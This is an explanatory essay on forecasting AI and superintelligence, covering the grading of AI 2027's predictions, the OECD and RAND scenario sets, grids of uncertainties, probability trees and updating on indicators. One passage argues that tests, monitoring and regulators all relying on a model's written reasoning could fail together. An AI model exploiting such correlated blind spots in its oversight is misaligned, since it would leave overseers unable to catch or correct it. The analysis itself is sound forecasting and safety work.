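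The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. Replying to the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed this mostly to the team having changed its mind about the starting level of the speed-up. A randomised trial by METR had since found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. The grade is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the speed-up was growing.

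Some claims can't go into such an average. One commenter on a forum copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong.

The design assumptions have barely been tested. The graders marked the passage about neural networks and text prediction as correct but called it an easy prediction, because it was already true in April 2025. The assumptions about continuous learning and reasoning in vectors can't be checked until 2027.

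The grading method also assumes that events will happen in the scenario's order, only faster or slower. If language models stalled and a different kind of system replaced them, a pace of 65% would be a meaningless average of two separate developments. The method is good for correcting dates, but forecasters can't use it to find out that they chose the wrong kind of system.

The story's claims about the end of 2026 are firmer. In a central version of its trajectory, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. On the estimates given earlier, Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon was roughly three to four hours in early 2026. Reaching 120 hours from there takes about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling, so the story is probably about a year too early on this measure.

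Kokotajlo wrote a similar story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right. The exceptions include US restrictions on chip exports to China, which came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024 as he expected, and a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so this isn't an independent review. Still, it is some evidence that a detailed story can get the general direction right over several years.

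### A few contrasting futures

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describe four futures that differ mainly in how fast AI improves:

| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Many tasks that take people hours, with frequent errors | Write detailed prompts, supply context and check the work |
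| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Define the tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Set general directions and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | Collaborate where necessary |

The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed experts, and listed the main trends and uncertainties, such as whether larger pretraining runs will keep producing better models. They then scored each scenario from 1 to 5 in nine areas, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, and extended past trends to check that the scores were reasonable.

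Each scenario also has two variants. "Forgetful AI" is a variant of the continued progress scenario. "Superintelligence" is a variant of the fastest scenario, and is the only one of the eight variants that focuses on superintelligence.

Because the scenarios describe abilities rather than designs, each is compatible with several kinds of AI system. That makes them more likely to stay useful, but it hides differences that affect later progress. For example, progress could stall because pretraining data ran out or because investors stopped funding the work. The scores in 2030 might be identical in both cases, but a new way of learning from little data would restart progress in the first and might do little in the second.

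Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their four futures, because the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. Testing whether a policy would work in all four doesn't require probabilities. But if a policy works in three and fails badly in the fourth, a government needs at least a rough idea of how likely the fourth is. Readers may also assume that the four futures are equally likely, although nobody has claimed this.

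Scenarios can be chosen for reasons besides plausibility. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, which the centre chose partly because they were varied and thought-provoking. Such a set can cover the extremes well, but readers can't infer from it what its creators expect.

### Grids of uncertainties

In a grid, forecasters list the uncertainties and the possible values of each. Every choice of one value per uncertainty is a candidate scenario. With n uncertainties that have k₁, k₂, …, kₙ values, there are

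k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

candidates. They then remove combinations that contradict themselves and merge those that lead to the same conclusion.

The simplest grid combines two uncertainties with two values each, which gives four scenarios. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) does this with the advance of AI and the development of workers' skills. Genewein and colleagues use a looser version and check each of their four pathways to superintelligence against a list of possible obstacles, such as a shortage of data.

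*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND, supplies material for a larger grid. It identifies three questions that divide experts:

- Will scaling up existing deep learning be enough for AGI? The review suggests watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle truly unfamiliar tasks.
- How quickly would AGI change the economy? Factories took decades to benefit from electricity, but an AI system might help people install it. This may stay unresolved until much more capable systems exist.
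- How quickly would AI improve after reaching human level? Improvement could be gradual, rapid, or held back for a long time by bottlenecks. The best evidence would be the share of AI research that AI does, but most of those data are private, and more automation might only keep progress at its present pace.

The first two questions have two answers each and the last has three, which makes 12 combinations. The review describes four positions: people who expect scaling to produce AGI by the early 2030s, two groups who think AGI will need new ideas, and people who expect slow economic change whatever happens in the laboratories. These positions are useful summaries of real opinions, but they leave out combinations that few people hold, one of which could turn out to be right.

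The first question is too broad for a grid about the design of superintelligence, because a "no" could mean either a new kind of network that still needs pretraining or a familiar network that learns without it. The grid should separate these two cases.

### Adding probabilities

A grid becomes a tree when forecasters put the uncertainties in order and give each answer a probability that depends on the answers before it. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster gives

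- a 0.93 chance that the first ASI has a neural core
- a 0.70 chance, if it does, that large-scale pretraining is central, in the sense that developers couldn't have built the system without it
- a 0.60 chance, if both are true, that its capabilities are uneven, meaning much further ahead of people in some fields than in others.

Three uncertainties with two values each would make eight combinations. The tree merges the four without a neural core into one branch and the two with a neural core but no central pretraining into another, which leaves four branches in total. The last column gives the assumed chance that rules based on training computation would catch the developer.

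| Branch | Calculation | Probability | Rules catch the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: neural core, central pretraining, uneven capabilities | 0.93 × 0.70 × 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.9 |
| The same with even capabilities | 0.93 × 0.70 × 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.9 |
| Neural core without central pretraining | 0.93 × 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| No neural core | 1 − 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.3 |

Each step of the default scenario is likelier than not, but the whole scenario probably won't happen. It is still the most likely of the four, so it is a sensible one to describe first. In that scenario the rules catch the developer with a probability of 0.9, but over the whole tree the figure is

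0.39 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.07 × 0.3 ≈ 0.75

The chance that the developer escapes the rules is therefore 25%, two and a half times what the default scenario suggests.

A tree also makes it easy to see which assumptions matter. The rules work equally well whether or not capabilities are even, so the forecaster could drop that question. The 0.93 is higher than the 85% that the previous section gave for the first ASI being neural, but using 0.85 only lowers the answer from 0.75 to 0.71. The 0.5 matters more. If the rules caught only one in five developers who did without central pretraining, the answer would be 0.66.

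### Changing the probabilities

Suppose the forecaster then sees evidence that, given a neural core, is four times as likely if pretraining isn't central as if it is. The odds that pretraining is central go from 7:3 to 7:12, so its probability falls from 0.70 to 7/19, or about 0.37.

If the evidence has no bearing on whether there is a neural core, the default scenario falls from 0.39 to about 0.21. The branch without central pretraining rises from 0.28 to 0.59 and becomes the most likely. The chance that the rules cover the developer drops from 0.75 to 0.62.

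Several observable events could be evidence of this strength:

- Ineffable Intelligence, or another company that avoids human data, demonstrates a system that learns to use ordinary office software it has never seen.
- A model trained on less than a hundredth of the usual amount of human-made text matches the leading models on a wide range of new tasks.
- A world model trained mostly by acting in simulations outperforms language models at running real laboratory experiments.

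A fall in pretraining's share of the computation would be much weaker evidence, because pretraining can remain necessary even if companies spend most of their money on reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives another example of an indicator that may not distinguish between two views. People who expect human-level AI after 2030 tend to predict slower progress on benchmarks. But someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect rapid progress on them and still think human-level AI is far away. High scores won't and shouldn't change that person's mind about when human-level AI will arrive.

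To fix an indicator in advance, a forecaster can write down the event, a deadline, who will decide whether it has happened, and how likely it is under each hypothesis. For the first event above, the forecaster might estimate a 20% chance by the end of 2028 if pretraining isn't central and a 5% chance if it is.

The same entry also determines how to update if no such demonstration occurs by the deadline. The chance of that is 95% if pretraining is central and 80% if it isn't, so the probability that pretraining is central should have risen from 0.70 to about 0.73 by then. Forecasters easily forget this update because no news report prompts it.

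They also have to avoid counting one event twice. If a second company copies the first one's method and gets the same result, multiplying by four again would lower the probability to about 13%. But the second result was predictable from the first, so it deserves much less weight.

The RAND review advises against letting indicators trigger policies automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and reached the top of benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. It is hard to know in advance which threshold will matter. This is a good objection to automatic policies but a much weaker one to automatic changes in probability, which are easy to reverse if the evidence turns out to be faulty.

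The two probabilities in each entry are still guesses, and little existing work helps to check them. According to the review, small teams or single authors produced most of the influential forecasting models, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce them. The review recommends forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, so that forecasters build a track record. In one such exercise, from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and professional forecasters underestimated progress on a mathematics benchmark. Accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to superintelligence, but forecasters who repeatedly misjudge progress a year ahead have good reason to give wider ranges for the next decade.

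### Where scenarios go wrong

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, although the invasion and the break together can't be more likely than the break alone. A reader of *AI 2027* can make the same mistake, because its sequence of causes and dates feels like evidence for the ending.

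A detailed scenario can be implausible as a whole even if each step is plausible, as critics argue, but people often exaggerate this by treating the steps as independent. Ten independent steps with a probability of 0.8 each have an 11% chance of all happening. Suppose instead that each step has a probability of 0.95 if AI research is easy to automate and 0.65 if it is hard, that the two cases are equally likely, and that the steps are otherwise independent. Each step still has an overall probability of 0.8, but the chance of all ten rises to about 31%.

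The opposite mistake is to assume that several safeguards will fail independently. If a company's tests, its monitoring and its regulators all rely on a model's written reasoning, and each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail together is closer to 10% than to the one in a thousand expected if they were independent.

Scenarios also go out of date, sometimes before publication. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and in their slowest scenario, capabilities plateau at about the level they had reached by then. Models have improved a great deal since, so a plateau would now be at a higher level. The RAND review's list of indicators puts models well below experts on ARC-AGI-2, but an earlier chapter reports a score of about 85%.

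Some organisations revise their scenarios. The British government replaced its five AI scenarios for 2030 because, as GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* explains, AI capabilities, investment and geopolitics had all changed since 2023. The AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model in December 2025, a clarification of its forecasts in January 2026 and its grades in February. By then Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of programming was 2029, later than the 2027 date in the story.

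Forecasts can change what they predict. The review gives the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that manufacturers felt they had to meet. A widely read story about a race to superintelligence could similarly persuade companies to race or governments to intervene. If it did, the story's later accuracy would partly reflect its influence.

### What a story can reveal

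Writing a scenario in detail exposes contradictions that a list of probabilities can hide. Suppose a forecaster thinks it likely that the leading company will be two months ahead of its rivals, that it will pause for six months if it finds a serious safety problem, and that it will still reach superintelligence first. Each claim sounds reasonable alone, but once the scenario has dates, the rivals overtake the company during its pause unless they pause too or somebody stops them. The forecaster has to change one of the claims or explain what holds the rivals back.

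The tree above would not have revealed this problem, because it has no dates. It also would not reveal the problem in a scenario where a company plans to spend a year learning from real experiments but has a superintelligence after three months. Writing a story is a good way to find such problems because the writer has to decide what everyone is doing at the same time.

Scenarios also make it easier to disagree usefully. The RAND review notes that a detailed story can force critics to say which step they find implausible. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a critic's response to *AI 2027*, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and nothing particularly scary will have happened. Both sides will be able to check these predictions when 2027 ends, though they may disagree about what counts as "meaningfully" self-improving or "scary".

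A forecaster doesn't need a story for every branch of a tree. In the example, the branch without central pretraining has a probability of 0.28 and accounts for more than half of the cases in which the developer escapes the rules, so it is the best candidate for a second story after the default scenario. That story would include when the developer starts, how much computation it uses and who could notice.
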